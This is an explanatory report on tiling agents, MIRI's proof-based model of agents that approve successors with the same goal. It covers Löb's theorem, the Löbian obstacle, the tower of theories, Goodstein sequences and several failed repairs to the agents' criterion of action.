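# Tiling agents: how a proof-based agent can approve successors with the same goal

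## Background: proof, trust and agents that build other agents

A tiling agent is a mathematical model of an agent that approves building successors much like itself, with the same goal, each of which can approve the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the idea in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. According to the paper's abstract, the name comes from the fact that agents that approve near-copies of themselves form a repeating pattern, as tiles do.

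Before an agent in this theory acts, it must prove that the action meets a fixed condition, called its criterion of action. Yudkowsky chooses proof over testing because the risk of a missed error accumulates. If an agent rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a fatal flaw that the tests miss, the chance that all thousand rewrites are harmless is about 37 per cent. Proofs do not carry a separate risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, however many rewrites there are.

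Yudkowsky did not expect a real AI to work like this. He compared the exercise to chess, arguing that a person who cannot say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to write a program that plays it on a real machine. One critic in the discussion under the announcement objected that there might be 10^10 equally plausible ways to model a self-improving system (one of the critic's examples was the Chinese economy), so work on any single one would probably never matter. Yudkowsky replied that a formal attempt is useful because one can state exactly where it fails. The 2013 paper already identifies two such failures, for agents that reason with probabilities and for agents with limited computing power.

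### Theories and what they prove

A formal theory consists of axioms in a precise language, together with everything that follows from them by logic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "T ⊢ φ" means that the theory T proves the sentence φ.

PA is a theory about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to express statements about proofs in it by giving every formula and every proof a code number. "The number t codes a proof of φ in T" is then an arithmetical relation, which a computer can check by going through the proof line by line. □φ abbreviates the sentence "there is a number t that codes a proof of φ in T". This is a sentence of arithmetic, which T itself may or may not prove, whereas T ⊢ φ is a fact about T, stated from outside. When more than one theory is involved, a subscript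 shows which one the box refers to, as in □_T φ.

The box obeys three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives for PA and which hold for the stronger theories in this literature too:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T can reason about chaining proofs together.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The first rule is itself something T can prove.

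The sentence □φ is a Σ1 statement, which means it has the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a computation can check P(n) for each n. "This program halts" is also Σ1, because it means "there is a number n such that the program stops at step n". A Π1 statement has the form "for every number n, P(n)", where P(n) is again checkable for each n. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 statement.

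PA proves every true Σ1 statement, because one can find a number that makes the statement true and write out the calculation as a proof. It does not prove every true Π1 statement, since no finite calculation covers all the cases. But a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove a false Π1 statement. If the theory proved "for every n, P(n)" and some n were a counterexample, PA would prove by calculation that P(n) fails, and the theory would contradict itself. Consistency is therefore enough to rely on a theory's proofs of Π1 statements, but not on its proofs of Σ1 statements.

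### A theory can be consistent and wrong

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, written ⊥ (for example, 0 = 1). A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the reverse fails. The theorem states that a consistent theory T containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols, T ⊬ ¬□⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that this limits only what T itself can prove, and a different theory may well prove that T is consistent.

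Let M be a program that runs through all the proofs of PA, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. PA is consistent, so M runs forever. But PA cannot prove that M runs forever, because this would amount to proving its own consistency. So PA with the added axiom "M halts" is consistent, but it is unsound because the axiom is false.

An agent that reasoned in this theory would never discover the mistake, because no observation ever refutes the axiom. After a million steps, the theory proves that M has not halted yet, and therefore that M will halt at some later step. The same thing happens after two million steps.

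A false statement about a program can be added to the axioms of PA without contradiction because the axioms don't describe only the ordinary numbers. A model of a theory is any structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA is the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on, but there are others. We can show this by adding to PA a new symbol c and the infinite list of axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies any finite set of them, so the extended theory is consistent. Every consistent theory of this sort has a model, so some structure obeys all the axioms of PA and contains an element larger than every ordinary number. Such elements are called nonstandard numbers, and a model that contains them is a nonstandard model. In a model of PA plus "M halts", the program halts at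 a nonstandard step, which no actual run reaches.

### Löb's theorem

The soundness schema of a theory T consists of the sentences □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ"), one for each sentence φ. In work on tiling agents, a theory "trusts" T when it proves every sentence in this schema. One would expect T to trust itself, since anyone who reasons in T accepts its theorems.

Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that T cannot do this:

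If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only where it already proves φ, and there the implication is trivial. T can also prove a version of the theorem about itself, T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The damage to self-trust takes one line. Suppose T proves its whole soundness schema, including the instance for ⊥:

T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, and so, by Löb's theorem, T ⊢ ⊥.

So a theory that trusts itself is inconsistent. (The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is only another way to write ¬□⊥, so Gödel's second theorem is the special case φ = ⊥.)

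Trusting a weaker theory is harmless. For example, PA together with the soundness schema of PA is a sound theory. But its extra axioms cover only proofs in the original PA, not proofs that use the extra axioms themselves. Trusting those proofs requires a further schema, and so on.

### The agent as builder

Yudkowsky devoted much of a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, to what this means for an AI that rewrites itself. He and others had debated the question about seven years earlier on SL4, an internet mailing list. *AI reflection problem*, a summary of the question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and use the results to modify itself, without losing any of its power to modify itself further. The obvious way to achieve this is to let the AI assume □φ → φ for every φ, but by Löb's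 theorem that assumption leads to a contradiction.

Benja Fallenstein recast the question as a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, in August 2012. A player starts with a score of one. In each round, an opponent called Professor Quirrell shows the player a computer program. The player can take the winnings, self-destruct, or accept the program, which doubles the score and lets the program make the player's next move. Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can, so the player should accept only programs that never self-destruct, and that accept only programs that never self-destruct, and so on.

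Fallenstein then defined a series of players, each using a stronger theory than the last. PA(0) is PA, and PA(n+1) is PA(n) plus the soundness schema of PA(n). The program AI(n) searches an enormous but fixed number of theorems of PA(n). If one of them is "the program on offer is safe", AI(n) doubles, and otherwise it takes the winnings. When Quirrell offers AI(6) to AI(7), AI(7) doubles, because AI(6) accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe and, by the axioms of PA(7), whatever PA(6) proves is true. When Quirrell offers AI(7) a copy of itself, AI(7) can't use this argument, because PA(7) has no such axioms about PA(7). Yudkowsky described the same loss in March 2013 in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, where he wrote that in the most obvious formalization, the proof system gets weaker with each successor.

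The post also proposed a solution, a single theory with a symbol K that stands for an unspecified level of this hierarchy. A reader soon found a mistake in the proof, which substituted the expression K−1 where only a definite number was allowed, and Fallenstein put a warning at the top of the post.

Other readers tried a simpler approach. A program can contain a description of its own source code (such a program is called a quine), so it can recognise an exact copy of itself and accept it without any general trust in its own theory. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these discussions, extended this approach to some variants of the program. This solves much of the game, but Yudkowsky objected that it solves the wrong problem, because it needs a special rule for "modify self" that does not apply to other actions. If the agent leaves its own code unchanged and builds a copy of itself out of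 transistors, the copy is just as much a successor, but the special rule does not cover it.

Tiling theory treats an agent that rewrites itself as one that builds a successor. The successor is another object in the world whose effects the builder has to judge. This report follows the 2013 paper in calling the builder, or parent, A1 and its offspring A0. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) also treat future versions of the agent as an ordinary part of its environment, and they trace the problems of self-reference to this.

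Recognising copies falls short for a second reason. If A1 could work out in advance everything A0 will do, it could check those actions one at a time and would hardly need to trust A0's reasoning. But then A0 could not be cleverer than A1, and Yudkowsky was interested in offspring with more memory and faster processors than their parents. Checking such an offspring case by case quickly becomes infeasible, because the number of cases is the number of possible sensor readings times the number of possible actions times the number of possible states of the world. A parent that can check a trillion cases, which is about 2^40, can vet only an offspring whose readings, actions and surroundings take at most about forty bits in total to describe.

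People manage this kind of judgement without listing cases. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its moves. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, and, as the Alignment Forum's page on *Vingean reflection* puts the point, this gave them good grounds for an abstract belief that it was trying to win. At a workshop in April 2013 Yudkowsky turned the idea into a rule for formal agents, the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The offspring's actions and sensor readings may appear in the parent's reasoning only inside quantifiers, that is, under a "for every" or a "there is". A1 may argue from a sentence like

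for every action b, if A0 does b, then b serves the goal,

and may not argue from "A0 will do this particular b, which serves the goal".

One commenter on Fallenstein's post disputed the link between prediction and trust. In a variant of the game where the time limit grows each round, the first program has no time to compute what its later successors will do, but one that recognises programs equivalent to itself still keeps doubling. This shows that a parent can sometimes trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. However, the example works because every accepted successor behaves just as the parent would with more time. Fallenstein thought that self-improvement would be severely limited if a successor could never do anything its parent would not.

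If an offspring is free to do better, A1 has to prove the general sentence, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving it. A0 acts on proofs in some theory T. If A1 also reasons in T, then to show that all of A0's actions serve the goal, it seems to need the premise that whatever T proves about an action is true. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* observed that any single proof would pose no difficulty. For each particular number t, T proves "if t codes a proof of φ, then φ", because T can either repeat the proof that t codes or verify by inspection that t codes no such proof. But A1 has to decide whether to build A0 before A0 has found any of its proofs, so it needs the statement for every t at once, and T cannot rule out that t is a nonstandard number, which codes no real proof.

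## The 2013 formalism: how one agent approves the building of another

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made A1 and A0 about as simple as minds can be while the problem still arises. They refined the model at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and one in April 2013. Yudkowsky announced the paper that June in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calling it an unreviewed early draft that might contain mathematical errors.

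### The world, the goal and the criterion of action

The model's world is deterministic, and both agents know all of it. The axioms of their theories describe its rules, its contents and the workings of any machine in it. The goal G is a sentence about how things turn out. G is either true or false, with no partial success, and the model does not use probabilities.

A0 reasons in a theory T0. Let does(b) stand for the sentence "A0 performs action b". In its first form, A0's criterion of action is:

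A0 performs b only if T0 ⊢ does(b) → G.

The criterion lets A0 take only actions that have a proof, but doesn't require it to take all of them. A0 may search for proofs in any order, give up early, or choose badly among actions that pass. It misses opportunities if it searches poorly, but it never acts without a proof, so later designs could leave the search to an untrusted component.

The arrow is the ordinary "if" of logic, so the conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false. If T0 proves that A0 will not perform b, it therefore also proves does(b) → G, and the criterion permits b, however harmful b would be. But if A0 then performed b, T0 would have proved something false. If T0 is sound, this cannot happen, and G is true whenever A0 performs a permitted action b, because does(b) and does(b) → G are then both true.

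The model uses first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not" and "for every object". Yudkowsky chose it because it comes with a lot of ready-made machinery for reasoning about proofs. He conceded that it fits most of the real world poorly. The exception is the inside of a computer chip, where engineers use energy to keep every bit at a definite value, and he expected an AI's self-modification to happen there, at least at first. Even there, he claimed only that something like mathematical proof may suit certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of an AI's development.

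He wanted the tiling model to be useful in the same way as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which had helped him and others state precisely what was wrong with AIXI. He said that a list of five key properties the tiling model lacks would be significant progress. He told the critic who had suggested the Chinese economy as an equally good model that he would be interested in a paper on an economy that builds another economy while all prices still derive from the same fixed prices on intrinsic goods. That would be another way to study how a goal survives when one system builds the next.

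### What A1 can prove about A0

A1 reasons in a theory T1. The formula builds(A0) means "A1 builds A0", and □₀φ means "T0 proves φ". Building A0 is an action like any other, so A1 may build A0 only if A1 proves builds(A0) → G. The obvious argument has three steps.

1. A1 inspects A0's design. It sees that A0's motors move only after a checking routine has accepted a proof in T0. Therefore:

   builds(A0) → for every b, does(b) → □₀(does(b) → G).

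2. A1 assumes that T0 is right about such matters:

   for every b, □₀(does(b) → G) → (does(b) → G).

3. A1 combines the two. Suppose that A1 builds A0 and that A0 performs b. From the design, T0 proves does(b) → G. Since T0 is right about this, does(b) → G is true. A0 does perform b, so G is true:

   builds(A0) → for every b, does(b) → G.

The action b remains universally quantified throughout, as the Vingean principle requires. A1 never works out which action A0 will choose. It reasons like a programmer who reads a program and sees that one line can run only after a certain test has succeeded.

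The inspection step requires no trust in T0, but it assumes that building A0 produces a machine that works as designed. In a later version of the argument, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) made this assumption a separate premise. The parent must prove that, with probability 1, the place where the offspring will run behaves like the intended program. Soares then relaxed the premise, since cosmic rays, a fault or a rival agent might spoil the construction. In the relaxed version, the parent accounts for the chance of failure and its consequences when it estimates whether building is worthwhile.

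A1 relies on its trust in T0 at the second step, which is an instance of a slightly stronger soundness schema than the one given earlier. The earlier schema has a separate axiom for each sentence, so A1 would have to go through A0's possible actions one at a time. Soares instead requires that, for every formula φ with one free variable, T1 proves "for every n, if T0 proves φ(n), then φ(n)", which lets A1 cover all the actions in one statement.

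### Why the criterion becomes "∅ or G"

Even if A1 may assume all this, it has not proved builds(A0) → G, because it has shown only that any action A0 takes will achieve G, not that A0 will take one. There may be no action that achieves G, or none that T0 can prove achieves it, or A0 may run out of time before it finds a proof. A1 would also have to show that A0's search succeeds, which could mean doing much of the search itself.

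Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore added a default outcome, written ∅. This is the harmless state of the world that results if an agent never acts. A1 can prove that if it builds A0 and A0 then does nothing, the result is ∅. So there are two cases. Either A0 acts, and G is true, or A0 never acts, and ∅ is true. A1 concludes:

builds(A0) → (∅ or G).

This is weaker than A1's criterion requires, so A1 is still not allowed to build A0. The remedy is to loosen the criterion so that A1 may perform any action that provably leads to "∅ or G".

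One might expect the criterion to need loosening again for A2, the agent that builds A1, and again for A3. It doesn't. Each of A1's actions leads to "∅ or G", and if A1 never acts the result is ∅. A2 can therefore conclude "∅, or else ∅ or G", which is the same as "∅ or G". From here on the criterion repeats unchanged, and A0 can use it as well:

An agent performs b only if its theory proves does(b) → (∅ or G).

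With G alone, a builder would have needed a more permissive criterion than its offspring, so no agent could have approved a copy of itself. The new criterion applies in the same way to moving a lever and building a successor, so it also avoids the special rule for "modify self" that Yudkowsky had objected to in the earlier proposals.

The criterion guards against harm but doesn't make an agent pursue its goal. A1 can satisfy it by building a brick, because a brick never acts and the result is provably ∅. The criterion also works only if doing nothing is safe. A1 can still give A0 extra aims, as long as they don't interfere with "∅ or G".

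### The two registers

An example shows how the proof works. A world contains two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. A0 can write a number into each or leave them untouched. If the two numbers add to 8 and multiply to 12, the payment is 20 dollars. If the registers stay untouched, the payment is 0. Any other result costs 1,000 dollars. So G is "the payment is 20 dollars", and ∅ is "the registers are untouched".

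A0 searches and finds the numbers 2 and 6. The rules of the world are axioms of T0, and T0 proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. This gives A0 a short proof that writing 2 and 6 earns 20 dollars, so it writes them.

A1 has to decide earlier, without having solved the puzzle. It knows from A0's design that if A0 writes some numbers x and y, then T0 proves that writing them leads to "∅ or G". If T0 is sound, writing them does lead to "∅ or G". The registers are then no longer untouched, so the payment must be 20 dollars. If A0 writes nothing, the payment is 0. A1 has therefore ruled out the loss of 1,000 dollars without knowing which numbers A0 will write.

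Suppose that A1 and A0 use the same theory, and A1 wants to be sure that A0 won't write 3 and 3. If A0 did write them, T0 would have proved that writing 3 and 3 leads to "∅ or G". T0 fully describes a deterministic world, so it would also prove, by following A0's computation, that A0 writes 3 and 3, and by simple arithmetic that this costs 1,000 dollars. T0 would then be inconsistent. A1 therefore needs to know only that T0 is consistent to rule out this and every other wrong pair. But T0 is A1's own theory, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, A1 cannot prove that it is consistent. A1 cannot approve a copy of itself this way, even for a puzzle about adding and multiplying small numbers.

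If A1 reasons in a stronger theory, such as T0 with the added axiom that T0 is consistent, the approval succeeds. Consistency is enough here because a finite calculation exposes any wrong pair. If G were instead "this program eventually halts", A1 would need a theory that establishes T0's soundness, because T0 could be consistent and still prove G falsely. For example, let M be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. PA plus the axiom "M halts" is consistent, but it falsely proves that M halts.

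In the register example, A1 could also avoid the problem easily by building an A0 that adds and multiplies the numbers before writing them, and stops if either result is wrong. A1 could prove this A0 safe from its program alone, without trusting any theory. This no longer works when A0 has to judge actions whose results it can't calculate beforehand, such as building an offspring smarter than itself.

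### The premise that A1 lacks

The abstract of the 2013 paper calls the general difficulty the Löbian obstacle. If T1 and T0 are the same theory, A1 can prove everything in the argument except the soundness of T0, which Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

The mathematician Nik Weaver attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and wrote up the difficulty in a form that doesn't involve successors with goals. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a certain sentence P. The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has proved P, the machine still may not act, because it knows that P is provable but cannot infer that P is true. It has to check every line of the proof, although it already knows that the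 check will succeed. The same problem arises without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that P is provable but the proof of P itself is astronomically long.

Both cases suggest that one should change the criterion and leave the theory alone. Weaver considers a machine for which "P is provable" licenses whatever P licenses. This handles the assistant and the very long proof, but two other cases escape it:

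- The machine may prove "P, or P is provable" without being able to prove either half. Each half would license the action, but the machine has neither.
- The condition for action may have the form "for every n, P(n)", and the machine may prove only that each P(n) is provable. No consistent theory of this kind can always pass from the second statement to the first. Let P(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the system". The system proves that each P(n) is provable, because either a calculation confirms P(n), or n codes a contradiction and the system proves everything. If it could go on to "for every n, P(n)", it would have proved its own consistency.

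Weaver's own proposal adds a new predicate, "is assertible", meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that everything it proves is assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no axiom for inferring P from "P is assertible", and because it does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Weaver shows that if the original arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible.

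This gives a machine reasonable grounds for acting on its assistant's report, if its criterion requires assertibility instead of truth. It works less well for a line of successors. If A0 acts on a proof that a sentence is assertible, A1 can conclude only that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible. A2's conclusion has a third layer of assertibility, and so on. Weaver's theorem covers any number of layers, so the extra layers do not lead the agents to accept false arithmetic statements, but the criterion is no longer exactly the same in each generation.

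### An offspring with sensors

So far A1 has known everything about the world that A0 knows. Suppose now that the required sum and product appear on a display that only A0 can read. A1 knows the rules of the game but not the two numbers. After reading the display, A0 adds the axiom "the display shows 8 and 12" to T0. A1's assurance that T0 is sound doesn't cover A0's later proofs, because they can use an axiom that A1 has never seen.

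An agent that never builds anything has the same problem with its own future. One commenter under Yudkowsky's announcement remarked that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Another thought that the important difference from existing AI lay more in how an agent reasons about such changes than in the rewriting of code. A sophisticated agent should be able to foresee that new evidence will change its beliefs, and to conclude that it will decide better as a result. Otherwise, its designers would have to build in "information is good" as a brute fact, which the commenter considered less robust.

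Yudkowsky and Herreshoff first describe a clumsy solution, which is to put the reading into the criterion:

When the display shows s, A0 performs b only if T0 ⊢ (the display shows s, and does(b)) → (∅ or G).

This works because a theory with an added axiom proves a sentence exactly when the original theory proves that the axiom implies the sentence. A0 can therefore do all its reasoning in T0 and treat the reading as a hypothesis. If A1 trusts T0, it can argue as before. The display shows s and A0 performs b, so both hypotheses of the proved conditional are true, and "∅ or G" follows.

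But the criterion now has to refer to the sensor, so an offspring with a new kind of sensor needs a new criterion, and its parent must know in advance what the sensor might show. If A1 checks every combination of readings separately, ten displays with a hundred possible readings each require 10^20 checks. It seems wrong that an accurate new sensor should make an agent so much harder to trust.

Soares's 2014 version also keeps the reading in the theorem that an agent must prove, but avoids the long list. Soares codes each pair of a reading and an action as a single number n, so one instance of the soundness schema, "for every n, if the offspring's theory proves φ(n), then φ(n)", covers every pair. The parent still has to know every possible reading, and there must be finitely many.

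The 2013 paper aims for a more general argument, in which A1 reasons that A0 starts with true beliefs, that its sensors add only true ones, and that logic leads from truths to truths, so whatever A0 comes to believe is true. A1 doesn't need a list of readings for this, but it must be able to talk about the truth of any sentence A0 might believe, including sentences about readings that A1 will never see. Arithmetic can't provide a way to do this, because Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own language. Set theory can define truth inside a particular structure if that structure is a set.

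So Yudkowsky and Herreshoff moved from arithmetic to ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory), a standard system of axioms for sets, and represented the environment by a set τ, for "territory". "τ ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in τ. The central lemma that A1 has to prove is:

builds(A0) → for every sentence φ, if τ ⊨ "A0 believes φ", then τ ⊨ φ.

A0 is part of its environment, so what it believes is itself a fact about τ, and both halves of the lemma concern the same structure. A1 proves the lemma by going through the ways in which A0 can acquire a belief:

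- A0's original axioms are true in τ.
- A sensor adds a sentence to A0's beliefs only if that sentence is true in τ. A0 comes to believe "the display shows 8 and 12" only when the display does show 8 and 12.
- Each rule of logic, applied to sentences that are true in τ, gives another sentence that is true in τ.

Suppose that A0 performs b. By its criterion, it believes does(b) → (∅ or G), and by the lemma this is true in τ. It is also true in τ that A0 performs b, so "∅ or G" is true there. The criterion no longer includes the sensor reading, and A0 can have any number of sensors as long as A1 can prove that each is accurate. If a faulty display could show 9 where the rules require 8, the proof would correctly fail at the second item.

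A1 needs stronger axioms to prove the lemma, so it now reasons in ZF. If A2 wants to build A1, it has to prove that A1's beliefs are also true, which requires a model of ZF, a structure in which the axioms of ZF hold. ZF cannot prove that such a model exists, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. So A2 needs ZF plus the axiom that ZF has a model. A3 needs a further axiom to trust A2, and so on, so every agent in the line has to give its offspring a weaker theory than its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that another construction in their paper would probably stop this growth in axioms, but they did not write out a proof. They also hoped for a version of the lemma that needs less set theory.

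## Why trust runs out after finitely many successors, and three repairs that failed

A1 can approve A0 only if T1 proves the soundness schema for T0, which says □₀φ → φ for every sentence φ. This makes T0 weaker than T1. If T0 proves φ, then T1 proves □₀φ, because the proof can be checked mechanically, and the schema then gives φ. So T1 proves everything that T0 proves. T1 also proves that T0 is consistent, which T0 cannot prove if it is consistent. A0 therefore has fewer theorems than A1, and any successor that A0 approves in the same way has fewer still.

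### The tower of theories

The simplest way to give every parent a stronger theory than its offspring is to start from a theory T that the programmers trust and define a series of stronger theories. T+1 is T plus the soundness schema of T (in the version with a free variable), T+2 adds the soundness schema of T+1, and so on. Fallenstein's players in the Quirrell game used much the same levels, with PA at the bottom. If T is sound, every level is sound, because each new axiom is true. So an agent that uses T+2 is right to approve an offspring that uses T+1, which is right to approve one that uses T.

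Fallenstein and Soares build the tower on ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice. In their example, an agent that starts at level 7 can rewrite itself into an agent at level 6, then 5, and after seven rewrites it reasons in plain ZFC. It can still act on proofs about levers and registers, but the argument that justified the earlier rewrites no longer applies, even if the next version would be almost identical to the current one. Fallenstein and Soares found that the same obstacle affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine could avoid the obstacle by rewriting itself only into systems with weaker theories, but they thought this undesirable.

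An agent that starts at level 1,000,000 can rewrite itself a million times. It can also start above all the finite levels, with the theory T+ω, which combines the axioms of T+1, T+2 and every later T+n. An agent that reasons in T+ω can trust each T+n but not T+ω itself, so it has to choose a definite n for its successor. It can choose 10^100, but the level still drops with each successor after that.

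Going higher again doesn't help. The levels are labelled by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity: 0, 1, 2, ..., then ω, ω+1, ω+2, ..., then ω·2, and much later ω². An agent in T+(ω+1) can build one in T+ω, which then has to choose a finite n for its own offspring's level, T+n. An agent in T+(ω·2) can start a line in which such a choice is made twice. But every offspring has a smaller ordinal than its parent, and no sequence of ordinals gets smaller forever. So every line of agents in the tower is finite, although it may be impossible to tell its length from the first agent alone.

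### What each step down costs

An offspring with a weaker theory has lost both the ability to approve successors and theorems that it might need for other decisions. A puzzle about whole numbers that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944 gives an example of such a theorem.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2. For example, 4 is 2^2. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3^3 − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 in base 3. Replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 = 41. The base rises by 1 at each step, and the next terms are 60, 83 and 109. The sequence keeps growing for a very long time, but it reaches 0 after roughly 7 × 10^121,210,694 steps. Goodstein's theorem states that such a sequence reaches 0 from any starting number.

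Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, sets out the proof, which replaces the base in each term by ω:

- 4 becomes ω^ω.
- 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.
- 60 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2.
- 83, which is 2·6² + 6 + 5, becomes ω²·2 + ω + 5.

Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base either way. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals shrink at every step, even while the numbers grow. Ordinals can't shrink forever, so the sequence must stop at 0. A line of agents in the tower ends for the same reason.

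For any particular starting number m, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, since this is a true Σ1 statement. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the general theorem that the sequence reaches 0 from every m. PA+1 does prove it. PA can show, by a uniform argument about ordinals, that it has a proof for each m, and PA+1 can then use the soundness schema for PA to conclude that the general theorem is true.

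Suppose that A1 reasons in PA+1 and its successor A0 reasons in PA. Either agent can start a machine that will read a number from a display, compute that number's Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0, and then do what the goal requires. Delay doesn't matter to the agents in this model. A1 can prove that starting the machine achieves the goal, whatever number the display shows. A0 can't prove this, so it has to pass up an action that its parent would have taken.

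A stronger base theory only changes where the loss occurs. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) describes variants of Goodstein sequences that separate weaker fragments of PA in the same way. It also introduces a new variant whose termination is true but unprovable in ID₂, a theory far stronger than PA.

Getting weaker at every step does not by itself mean that a line of successors must end. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 get smaller forever and never fall below 0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a line of agents that behaves like this, or for a criterion of action that would let every agent keep the same theory. Their 2013 paper describes three failed attempts.

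### A criterion that refers to itself

Write safe(b) for "does(b) → (∅ or G)". A1 is stuck because it can establish □safe(b) and needs safe(b). Perhaps the criterion should also accept actions that are provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, lets a formula refer to itself, much as a quine contains its own source code. It supplies a formula ψ for which T proves:

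ψ(b) ↔ (safe(b) or □ψ(b)).

Under the new criterion, an agent performs b only if T ⊢ ψ(b). If A0 performs b, A1 can conclude □ψ(b). ψ(b) then follows from the definition, so A1 doesn't need the soundness schema. One would expect any proof of ψ(b) to lead back, after some number of layers, to a proof that b is safe.

This repair fails. T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b), which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so T proves ψ(b) for every action b, including the most destructive one available. ψ(b) is true because it is provable, and the "safe(b)" in its definition plays no part. Löb proved his theorem to answer the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability must be provable.

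The same thing happens to any criterion C if an agent can conclude that an action meets C whenever its offspring proves this. If T proves □C(b) → C(b) for every action b, then every action meets C.

### A plain descending sequence

The tower has a bottom because it starts from T and builds upwards. Suppose we instead use an infinite descending list of theories with no bottom, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, where each Uₙ consists of PA plus the soundness schema of Uₙ₊₁. (A single program can list the axioms of Uₙ for any n, using its own source code to describe Uₙ₊₁, so the definition isn't circular.) An agent in U₀ could build one in U₁, which could build one in U₂, and so on without end, and every agent would trust at least PA.

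Unfortunately, all of these theories are inconsistent. U₁ differs from U₀ only in its numbering, so trusting the next theory is too much like trusting oneself. The exact proof is short. Let χ be the sentence "for every n, Uₙ is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves χ.
2. Every Uₙ contains PA, so every Uₙ proves χ, and in particular proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, because the soundness schema has an instance for ⊥.
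4. So every Uₙ is inconsistent, which is χ.

PA proves "if PA proves χ, then χ", so by Löb's theorem it proves χ. U₀ contains PA, so U₀ proves that U₁ is inconsistent. But U₀ also proves that U₁ is consistent, so U₀ is itself inconsistent. The same argument applies to every other theory on the list.

The proof uses only the ⊥ instance of the soundness schema, so it would work just as well if each theory asserted only that the next is consistent. But PA must prove, as a single statement, that step 3 holds for every n. The paper's repaired sequence attaches a condition to each theory's trust, chosen so that PA can prove the condition for each n separately but can't prove that it holds for all n.

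### Provable to any depth

If the programmers trust T, then a proof in T that "T proves safe(b)" is as good to them as a proof of safe(b) itself. The same is true of a proof that T proves that T proves it. Since each generation of agents adds one such layer, one might accept any number of layers. Let □^k stand for k boxes in a row, with k = 0 meaning no box. The criterion becomes:

An agent performs b only if T ⊢ there is a k such that □^k safe(b).

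If A0 performs b, A1 can conclude that T proves "there is a k such that □^k safe(b)". If A1 knew that A0's proof gave a specific k, such as 3, it could add a box and get k = 4. But A0's proof may show only that some k exists, and A1 can't rule out that every such k is nonstandard. Similarly, if M never halts, PA plus "M halts" still proves that M halts at some step. Weaver's machine had a similar problem when it had proved "P, or P is provable" but could not prove either half.

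A1 would need T to prove that if b provably meets the criterion, then b meets it. But by Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action meets the criterion, just as it did with ψ.

The 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* gets further with a related idea. In its version of the problem, a program decides whether to accept some chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. Every program in the line should accept the chocolate. The post defines a program as good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. The proposed program always accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor only if it finds a proof that the successor is good. It can prove that it is good itself, because it meets both conditions by design.

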